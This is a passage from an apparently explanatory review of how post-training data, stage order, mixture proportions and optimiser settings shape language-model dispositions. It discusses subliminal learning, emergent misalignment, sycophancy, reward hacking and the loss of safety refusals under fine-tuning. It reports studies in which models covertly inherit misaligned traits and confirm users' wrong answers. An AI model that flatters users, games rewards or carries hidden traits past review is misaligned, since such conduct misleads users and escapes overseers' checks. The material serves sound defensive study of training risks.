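Training a fresh model with a persona prompt left the habit almost entirely confined to that persona. After an earlier stage had taught the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points. (There may be no interaction in log-odds, because this rise and a rise from 0.16% to 0.4% both multiply the odds by 2.5.) A team that tested the persona data on a fresh model would therefore conclude that the habit stays confined to the persona.

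An earlier stage can affect how far a later habit spreads even when it taught a different behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic under a persona prompt, the rate of sycophancy was 20.7 points higher under that prompt than under others. When the models had first gone through a goblin stage, the gap was only 7.4 points. The size of this effect varied between pairs of behaviours. All of these runs used SFT, whereas OpenAI's goblins came from reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't confirm what happened in ChatGPT.

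Zhao and colleagues also found that they could largely confine the habit to the training prompt by mixing in responses that the starting model had written without a system prompt. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0%, without reducing them under the training prompt. But the method preserves whatever the starting model already does, so it would preserve a habit inherited from an earlier generation.

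### Why a change in values would be harder to trace

The word "goblin" is easy to find with a text search of live traffic, rollouts and training data, and users can notice even a single odd use. OpenAI could also compare the rewards of rollouts with and without the word. Even so, about four months passed between the first check and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and by then another model was in training.

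Sycophantic responses can't be found with a search term, because "You're completely right" is a good response to a user who is right. Counting them requires knowing the correct answer to each question. Data that makes a model sycophantic may contain no sycophantic responses. In the sycophancy data that Zhao and colleagues used, the user always proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises and confirms the answer, so a reviewer could check every example and find no errors. Models trained on this data under a persona prompt confirmed wrong answers 67.1% of the time under that prompt and 46.1% under other prompts.

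### Subliminal learning

The praise in that dataset might make a careful reviewer suspicious. But in subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a student model acquires a teacher's disposition from data that seems unrelated to that disposition.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers and kept 10,000 completions. They then fine-tuned a student on these lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the system prompt. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt, and asked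 both students to name their favourite animal.

In many cases, the students named the teacher's favourite more often than the controls did. When the researchers extended the experiment to politicians, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and it also varied by animal and model. Qwen students trained on numbers were less likely than the controls to name the teacher's favourite when it was the elephant, dog or tiger, and Ministral, another open model, showed almost no effect.

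Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's sequences from control sequences, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Harmful dispositions can pass to a student in the same way. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026; not the GDPO team) reports that students trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time.

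### Why a shared starting point matters

Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a quantity that they call the preference gap. For a response r to a prompt p, it is

G = log P(r | biased system prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral system prompt, p)

A positive gap means the biased prompt makes the response more likely. The average gap over the teacher's own responses is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the biased prompt changes what the teacher writes, even if only in its choice of digits.

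Suppose the average gap is 0.01, so a typical sequence is about 1% likelier under the biased prompt. A guess from one sequence about whether the teacher was biased would be barely better than chance. But over 10,000 sequences the gaps add up to about 100, so the whole dataset is about e¹⁰⁰ times likelier under the biased prompt. Because the student trains on the whole dataset, it can pick up a signal too weak to detect in any one example. Liu and colleagues observed this build-up in training. An example's gap correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student, at 0.05 to 0.27. When they trained students on groups of examples with different average gaps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's total movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

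This works only if the student associates the same digits with the same preference as the teacher does. If the student starts from the teacher's weights, changes that make the teacher's sequences more likely also tend to move it towards the state that the biased prompt produced. Another model's weights connect digits and preferences differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, but not a complete absence, and they cite a study that observed it between model families in records of agents' work.

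Post-training often meets this condition. When a developer uses a checkpoint's rollouts to retrain the model it came from, the teacher and student have the same starting point. Olmo 3's preference data, by contrast, came partly from Qwen models, which makes subliminal transfer less likely. Visible habits, such as mentioning goblins, can spread without a shared starting point because any model can learn to imitate a word.

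A student can also pick up a teacher's preference without training on text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which a judge scored. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that preferred a certain animal, and the student trained only on its own lists and the judge's scores. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal relative to a student whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

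Subliminal learning may not matter much in large training runs. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained with a ChatGPT system prompt on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

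These results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile, but they don't rule it out in commercial models. Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. The effect's sensitivity to the prompt also offers little protection if a product uses the same system prompt in training and deployment.

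### What a data reviewer can check

Developers can filter out a visible habit once they know what to look for, although OpenAI's experience with pigeons and frogs shows that even compiling a list of words to filter takes some investigation. Filtering is not a reliable way to remove a subliminal habit. The same file of numbers may change one student model's preferences and have no effect on another's, so the cause is an interaction between the data and the student's starting weights. Approval of the data alone is therefore weak evidence that a student won't pick up a subliminal habit.

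A reviewer can still ask which model wrote each example, what system prompt it was given, and whether the student shares that model's starting point. Using a teacher from another model family should reduce the risk. Rewriting the examples is less reliable. Liu and colleagues cite work in which transfer between copies of the same model still occurred after the examples were rewritten.

A reviewer with access to the teacher could also add up the preference gaps over the whole dataset, but would have to guess the teacher's disposition. The training method that Liu and colleagues propose requires the same guess. It limits how far the student moves in a specified direction, and it cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. The guess could be wrong, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits that are merely related to the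 teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method, STIFLE, that needs no prior knowledge of the trait. However, it assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, and the experiments used only one 7-billion-parameter model with small LoRA add-ons.

Records of where data came from are most useful after someone finds a fault. When OpenAI identified the Nerdy reward, it could search its data for creature words. If the reward had favoured flattery instead, the safest response would have been to set aside all rollouts from models trained with that reward. A developer can do that only if it has recorded which model produced each example.

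## Data proportions, learning rates and training length

Two recipes can use the same datasets and rewards in the same order and still produce models with different dispositions, because they use them in different doses. A component's dose depends on its share of the data, the number of updates and the size of each update. Developers can change all three after someone has approved the data, so it matters whether a result at one dose holds at another.

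### How much bad data causes emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is convenient for studying data proportions because researchers can choose exactly how many bad examples to include. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. With insecure code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples were bad, while 25% was enough with subtly incorrect health advice.

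These figures are not safe limits. Wang and colleagues say their result is not a lower bound, because much smaller fractions of the data have changed models' behaviour in studies of deliberate data poisoning.

The models also changed internally before their test scores did. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made GPT-4o give misaligned answers. When 5% of the examples (300) were bad, this feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in aligned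 models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

An apparent threshold may come partly from the scale of measurement. In a hypothetical example, a model gives misaligned answers 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning, and each additional 10 percentage points of bad data adds 1 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Share of bad data | Misaligned answers |
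|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 100% | 69% |

In a test with 800 answers, about one would be misaligned if bad examples made up 25% of the training data, and about 120 would be if they made up 75%. Misalignment would seem to begin somewhere between those shares, even though each extra bad example has the same effect on the log-odds at every share. We don't know whether real models follow a curve like this, but it would explain how an internal feature can change long before the test score does.

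Where a threshold falls also depends on the grader. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores answers for coherence and misalignment, with default cut-offs of 50 and 30, and notes that the reported rate depends on both. With a stricter grader, misalignment could therefore appear at a lower share of bad data in the same models. Averages also hide some of the variation. When Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, conditional misalignment rose steadily overall but fell on some questions.

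Dilution can also fail almost completely when the bad behaviour is tied to a trigger. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical data with no benign examples gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the trigger was present. When 50% of the training data was benign, the rate was still 19.2%. Without the trigger, it never exceeded 0.5%.

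### Why the rest of the mixture matters

The single-weight model from the discussion of stage order helps explain why the same share can have such different effects. Suppose the weight θ starts at 0, which is good behaviour, and a share p of the data pulls it towards 1, which is bad behaviour. If the rest of the data pulls it back towards 0, then after T steps with learning rate η

θ = p [1 − (1 − η)^T]

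If the rest of the data doesn't depend on this weight at all, then

θ = 1 − (1 − pη)^T

With p = 5% and η = 0.01, the two cases start out almost the same and end far apart.

| Steps | Other data pulls back | Other data is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Early in training, both formulas are close to pηT, the product of the bad data's share, the learning rate and the number of steps, so the total amount of bad data matters and the rest of the mixture barely does. Later, the weight levels off at the bad data's share if the other data pushes it back down, whereas neutral data only slows its growth. These two cases can't be distinguished in a short pilot run.

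In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues used, the remaining examples were correct answers to the same kind of task, so they probably counteracted the flawed ones. In a large post-training dataset, most of the other data is about something else and may do little to directly counteract a few flawed examples. This is a reason to expect lower thresholds in such datasets, but a language model has many weights, and the toy model can't be used to estimate how much lower.

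Early movement is proportional to pηT, so doubling either the share of bad data or the learning rate doubles it, and doubling both quadruples it. A share approved at one learning rate therefore still has to be tested at any other.

The effect of training data also depends on when it is used. Wang and colleagues made a GPT-4o model misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on correct code. About 120 correct examples were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment on their test. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%. After such a repair, a model can score well on a test but still misbehave in other contexts, as in conditional misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prioritise checking data used near the end of training.

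### Five per cent of beneficial data

Small amounts of good data can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, another OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The baseline used only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other model, the researchers replaced 5% of that data with synthetic conversations that reward fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. In one conversation, a user asks whether a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier is real, and the grading criteria reward retracting the claim.

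The model with the beneficial data did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other areas. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, as were declines on 3 evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then limited the 5% to conversations about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose by only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. A third model, whose 5% excluded health and science, still improved on health evaluations, so the gains don't come only from practising the tested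 subjects.

Five percent of good data had a large effect while 5% of bad data left the misalignment score at zero, but these percentages aren't comparable because the first is a share of reinforcement learning and the second a share of imitation examples. The tests also differ in sensitivity. Scores on most of the OpenAI evaluations could still rise or fall noticeably, whereas a misalignment rate near zero may change very little even when the log-odds shift considerably. Much of the standard reinforcement learning data may also have neither encouraged nor discouraged the beneficial traits, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

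All three beneficial mixtures used 5%, so the results don't show whether 1% would have been enough, or whether 20% would have brought further gains or made the three declines worse. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between repeated training runs.

The beneficial data may make a model harder to corrupt later. Across five health and mental-health evaluations, a prompt asking for a bad medical adviser cut the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. That model also degraded less when fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, but Jagadeesh and colleagues compared it in that test with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general.

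### Mixing data can hide what a model learned

Proportions also affect how much a reviewer can learn by looking inside the finished model. In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They fed both versions ordinary web text and averaged the difference over the first few tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had been trained on false facts about baking, and when they added the difference to its activity, it began putting recipes in unrelated answers.

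An AI agent with access to these readings identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could only prompt the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 attempts.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was strong because every training example shared a subject. To test this, they added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text, as used in pretraining, to 40,000 documents teaching false facts. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace significantly. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. In one of the three models, the trace never disappeared completely.

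The added text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. The trace therefore faded faster than the belief did, so a missing trace is poor evidence that a dataset taught a model nothing.

This casts some doubt on using the "toxic persona" feature as an early warning in a real post-training recipe. Wang and colleagues tested the feature after brief fine-tuning on a single kind of task. Minder and colleagues found unusually clear traces after this kind of training, but few or none after broad chat training. However, the two studies measured different things, and the mixing experiment covered only false-fact models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that mixing would also hide the persona feature.

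### How optimiser settings determine the distance travelled

The other part of the dose is how far training moves the weights. If a dataset has N examples, the model goes through it E times (E epochs), and each update averages the gradient over a batch of B examples, the number of updates is

T = NE / B

If the gradient stays roughly constant, with length g, plain gradient descent moves the weights a total distance of about

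η × T × g = ηNEg / B

Halving the batch size doubles the number of steps for the same data, so it moves the model about as far as doubling the learning rate.

Each batch also pushes the weights in a random direction that depends on which examples it contains. These random movements partly cancel out, and their typical total is ησ√(NE)/B, where σ measures how much gradients vary between examples. Like the systematic movement, this total is proportional to η/B, so smaller batches and higher learning rates increase both. However, the random part grows only with the square root of the number of epochs.

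Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before making one update, has the same effect as a larger batch. With optimisers that rescale gradients, these formulas are only a rough guide, but more updates at a higher learning rate still generally move the model further from its starting point.

### Ordinary data and the loss of refusals

Most of the evidence about these settings comes from studies of refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data makes safety-trained models comply with more harmful requests. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday tasks, and trained for one epoch. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to a set of harmful instructions.

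| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 128. Qi and colleagues then tried a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batch sizes of 16 to 64, which raised the ratio of learning rate to batch size to as much as 20 times the recommended value. Harmfulness generally increased with the higher rate and smaller batches.

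Mixing in examples of refusals helped, but the benefit levelled off. Adding 250 of them to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the original rate. Refusals had a much larger effect when mixed with 100 explicitly harmful examples, where 50 of them cut the rate from 91.8% to 26.4%, so the amount of refusal data needed depends on the data it is mixed with.

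Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimiser settings cause much of the loss of safety from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned small Llama models on Dolly and adjusted the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, adding epochs to make up for slower learning. The share of unsafe answers fell from 15.96% to 4.62%, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following, stayed similar. Keeping a running average of the weights, which changes more gradually than the weights themselves, lowered the unsafe share to around 3%.

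The data mattered at least as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues also trained on ORCA, another instruction dataset, and found almost no unsafe answers (0.0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000). ORCA didn't seem similar enough to safety data to explain this. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, and its effect can differ between instruction datasets that look alike to a reviewer.

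Careful settings may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained certain refusal phrases, so an answer that apologised and then complied could be counted as safe. MT-Bench also doesn't show whether the slower runs learned as much from the new data. *DataRx* (2026) found that a higher learning rate generally gave better accuracy on the task the model was learning, so a developer may have to give up some of the benefit of fine-tuning to protect refusals. Mistral, the model with the weakest safety training in that study, became substantially less safe even at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. *DataRx* suggests that earlier work underestimated the risk by testing low learning rates on models that already refused reliably.

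The studies also disagree about training length. Qi and colleagues found that more epochs don't necessarily increase harmfulness, possibly because overfitting also makes a model worse at answering harmful requests. Kim and colleagues found that at a low learning rate, more epochs reduced unsafe answers from 15.56% to 8.56%. But *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that unsafe answers rose steadily as training continued, for every dataset and model it tested, though less for mathematics and code than for harmful data. The defences tested delayed the rise but didn't stop it.

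These results may all be correct for their own models, data and settings, so training for fewer epochs is not a general safety rule. At a high learning rate, most of the damage may happen in the first epoch, with later epochs adding little. At a low rate, as Kim and colleagues suggest, extra training may let the model settle on parameters that work for both safety and the new task. On data that conflicts with refusing, every additional epoch trains the model further away from refusal.

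The direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights also matters, not just their distance from the starting model. *AsFT*, a paper about preserving safety during fine-tuning, defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and an unaligned one. Moving the weights along this direction preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it quickly damaged it. Two fine-tuning runs could therefore move the weights equally far and produce very different refusal rates.

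*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how far the weights drift in dangerous directions over a whole training run. It also surveys explanations for why this drift happens easily, including evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response and a small fraction of the weights. SafeLoRA, a method described in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), compares each weight update with the change that originally made the model safe, and projects the update onto that change if the two differ too much. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning usually moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than removing it.

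### When stronger optimisation reverses the effect

Changing the dose has mostly changed the size of an effect so far, but it can also change the sign. The covariance formula for RLHF weights each response by e^(βr), so as β increases, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many with moderate ones.

Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which rare, very high-scoring corrections reverse a tendency to agree. The reverse case, in which the rare high scores go to agreement, is more worrying. Suppose every response that corrects the user's mistake scores 1. Of the responses that agree with the mistake, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because the reward model badly overrates their flattery. The average agreeing response scores 0.03, far below the average correction, so a reviewer comparing the averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

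The average weights of the agreeing and correcting responses are

m₁ = 0.99 + 0.01e^(3β)

m₀ = e^β

Sycophancy rises when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, ideal RLHF gives these results:

| β | m₁ | m₀ | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 18.5% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.72 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 5.02 | 7.39 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 82.0 | 20.1 | 50.5% |
| 5 | 32,691 | 148 | 98.2% |

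Weak optimisation halves the rate of agreement. Somewhat stronger optimisation starts to undo the improvement, and beyond β ≈ 2.25 the model is more sycophantic than it was before optimisation. At β = 3, agreeing responses are rare, but each has about 400 times the weight of a correction.

These responses are hard to find beforehand because they make up only 0.2% of the starting model's output. A reviewer who drew 128 responses to the prompt would have a 77% chance of missing them entirely. In that case, the reviewer would estimate m₁ as 1 at every β and predict that optimisation of any strength would reduce sycophancy.

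Best-of-N sampling behaves in the same way. In this example, it returns an agreeing response if at least one of the N samples is a rare high scorer, or if all of them are ordinary agreeing responses. The rate of agreement is therefore

1 − 0.998^N + 0.198^N

The sycophancy rate under best-of-N sampling is 20% at N = 1, about 1% at N = 4, 18% at N = 100 and 86% at N = 1,000. A team that tested only N = 4 would conclude that the reward model was an excellent defence against sycophancy.

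In actual reinforcement learning, a group of 16 rollouts for this prompt would include one of the rare responses only about 3% of the time. Early in training, sycophancy would probably fall as the model learned to prefer corrections, and it might rise much later if the rare responses became more common. Capping every reward at 1 would prevent the reversal here, because no agreeing response could then score higher than a correction.

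The example is theoretical and assumes a fairly extreme gap between ordinary and rare responses, but its main feature is realistic. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward scores of agreeing and correcting responses can be skewed differently, so comparing their averages doesn't show which group has more of the highest scores.

### What a test at one dose can establish

A good test at one dose gives direct evidence about the model trained at that dose, but extending the result to other doses means assuming the shape of the curve between them. The evidence supports different assumptions for different components. Sycophantic hint-following was absent when 25% of users' hints were right and nearly complete at 50%. Refusals recovered with the first few hundred safety examples and then stopped recovering. In the invented reward example, the curve goes down and then up.

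Whether a lower dose is safer than the tested one depends on what is being reduced. For bad examples in a fine-tuning set, it is reasonable to assume that a smaller share is safer, because overall misalignment usually rises with the share. That assumption isn't reasonable for optimisation strength, since in the original example from Shapira and colleagues, agreement rises under weak optimisation and falls under strong optimisation. Reducing the dose of a remedy can also make matters worse.

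A model that gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent trials could still have a true misalignment rate as high as about 0.37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On the invented curve for bad data, a model reaches that rate when about 36% of its data is bad, and doubling that share would raise the rate to about 12%. More test questions would help detect this risk, as would a graded score or an internal measurement that can change before visible failures appear.

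Safeguards also need testing at more than one training length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who penalised a model during training for activating features linked to misalignment. By the second epoch, training had bypassed the penalty. A test after only one epoch would have overstated the safeguard's reliability.

If a developer expects to adjust a setting, testing the highest and lowest values under consideration is more informative than testing the planned value twice. A third value in between can reveal a nonlinear effect. At least some of these runs also need to vary the settings together, because a higher learning rate can give an approved share of data the effect of a larger share.

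Training length takes less compute to vary than data proportions or learning rates, because the developer can test checkpoints saved during a single run. But many recipes gradually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. A checkpoint from halfway through such a run therefore lacks the small final updates that a complete run of half the length would include, and the two models may behave differently.

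## When components can be reviewed separately

Compositional review means judging a whole training recipe by reviewing its components separately. If it worked, developers could change one dataset or reward without retesting everything else. It requires a property that reviewers can check in each component, a rule for combining the results into a conclusion about the whole recipe, and a proof or good evidence that the rule holds.

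In the simplest case, the whole has a property whenever every part has it. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) calls such a property compositional. Some properties of training data are compositional. For example, if no dataset in a mixture contains a customer's phone number, the mixture doesn't contain one either.

A disposition belongs to a trained model, so a reviewer of components has to check each one for a property that predicts the model's disposition. The simplest rule, approving a combination if every component passes, fails when the check is whether training with that component alone makes the model more sycophantic. In the arithmetic experiment with users' hints, neither the reward for correct answers nor the hints alone would have taught the model to follow wrong hints, but the two together did.

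### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Software engineers have a more careful rule, called assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces to a 1985 paper by Pnueli. Each component has a guarantee about its own behaviour, which holds only if the rest of the system meets a stated assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the usual notation:

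⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

If component M guarantees property G in any surroundings that satisfy assumption A, and a second component always satisfies A, then the two together satisfy G.

*End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A program stores data in an array of ten buckets, numbered 0 to 9. It chooses a bucket by calling the function hash(k, range), which divides the key k by range and returns the remainder. A key of 47 and a range of 10 give bucket 7. The function assumes that range is not zero, because dividing by zero would crash the program, and it guarantees a result below range. The calling code always passes 10 as the range, so the assumption holds, the result is always below 10, and the program never reads past the end of the array.

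Another programmer can now rewrite the function without anyone rechecking the calling code, as long as the new version keeps the guarantee. Wu and colleagues used this kind of reasoning on a program written in two languages. They verified the two modules separately and then proved that the combined program was safe.

Guarantees can also be chained. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) proves a rule of the form "if A ensures R, and R ensures G, then A ensures G." The rule seems well suited to post-training, where each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint.

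### A contract for a training stage

For a training stage, the contract would be "if the incoming model satisfies P, the outgoing model satisfies Q". In the preference stage from the earlier example, raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and β is 5, so ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of agreeing with a user's mistake by 7.6. For the model to agree with at most 10% of mistakes after this stage (Q), it must agree with at most 1.4% before it (P). A model that agrees with 1% of mistakes meets this condition, but not after a fine-tuning stage raises its rate to 20%. Checking the contract would have ruled out the bad combination without anyone training the combined model.

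This works because the example has only two kinds of response, agreeing and correcting, and raters have the same preference in every comparison. A condition on the starting model's rate of agreement isn't enough in the earlier example, where the reward model badly overrates 1% of agreeing responses. At β = 5, a model that agrees 20% of the time before training agrees 98.2% of the time afterward if it sometimes writes the overrated responses, but only 0.2% of the time if it never does.

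P would therefore have to limit the rare responses too. To keep agreement below 10% after training, those responses could make up no more than about four in a million of the starting model's responses. To be 95% confident that the model meets this limit, a tester would have to draw about 750,000 responses to this one prompt and find none of the rare ones. A real training run draws far fewer rollouts and might never sample one, so the limit is stricter than necessary in practice. But then whether the stage's guarantee holds depends partly on which responses the run happens to sample.

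A stage can generally strengthen anything in the incoming model that tends to go with high reward, so P would have to cover all of it, including behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Measuring the model's outputs may not be enough either, because in the experiments on bad training data, an internal feature linked to misalignment became more active while the misalignment score was still zero.

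In capability training with real models, Acikgoz and colleagues found that RLVR worked better after distillation than after SFT, even though the two groups of checkpoints had similar accuracy before RLVR. Their entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, also overlapped considerably. A contract based on accuracy and entropy would have treated these checkpoints as interchangeable.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that whenever two communicating programs together satisfy a property, some assumption about the second program is strong enough to let an engineer prove it. The proof uses the whole second program as the assumption. The equivalent in training is to assume that the incoming model is exactly one particular checkpoint. That assumption can be true, but it stops being true as soon as someone changes the SFT data, so it saves no testing.

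*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* notes that for any program component with finitely many states, an algorithm can construct the weakest assumption about the component's surroundings that is sufficient for its guarantee to hold. No comparable method exists for a training stage. Developers can only run the stage on a few starting models and hope that others behave similarly.

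Evidence from such tests also weakens as the chain gets longer. Suppose a recipe has eight stages, as Rufus-Air does, and each contract has a 95% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance that all eight are correct is about 66%.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is still valid for training, but the contracts it starts from are hard to establish. A training stage receives billions of weights and can change any of them, whereas the hash function only receives two numbers and returns one.

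### When separate effects roughly add up

A less ambitious approach is to measure each component's effect and add the results. This doesn't require a complete description of the incoming model, but the interaction between components must be small.

Suppose component A on its own moves the starting weights by τ_A, and B on its own moves them by τ_B. Let f be the behaviour of interest and H the matrix of its second derivatives. If someone adds both movements to the starting weights, the interaction is approximately

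I ≈ τ_Aᵀ H τ_B

The interaction depends on the product of the two stages' updates, so halving both updates divides it by four, while each separate effect only halves. If the separate effects are 2 and 3 points and the interaction is 1 point, halving both updates reduces them to roughly 1, 1.5 and 0.25 points. When the updates are small enough, adding the separate effects gives a good approximation of the combined effect. Training the stages in sequence adds another source of interaction, because the first stage changes the gradients of the second.

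Research on task arithmetic tests how far this approximation extends. In this method, researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks, subtract the starting weights from each result to get a "task vector", and add the vectors together. This works well if each vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task, a property called weight disentanglement. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) states that plain addition is prone to interference, because overlapping updates often conflict and make the combined model worse.

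*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Interference was very low close to the starting weights, which helps explain why task arithmetic works better after fine-tuning with small learning rates and few steps. People who use task arithmetic also usually get the best results by shrinking the task vectors before adding them. Replacing the model with its linear approximation around the starting weights reduced interference further, but the linear models performed worse on the tasks.

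A second condition is that the components affect different parts of the model. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that interference is approximately zero if the linear approximation holds and the tasks rely on separate features. Training on one task then barely moves the weights that the other task uses. Separate features are plausible for formatting tables and translating Finnish, but much less so for several datasets that all train the model to talk to users.

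Components that don't interfere with each other at the start of training may do so later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if harmless fine-tuning initially avoids the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the training loss can steer the weights into them. Under its assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Doubling the length of a run would multiply the damage by 16, and a pilot run a tenth as long would show only a ten-thousandth of the full run's damage. The assumptions may not hold for every training recipe, but checking gradient overlap at the start of training isn't enough to rule out later interference.

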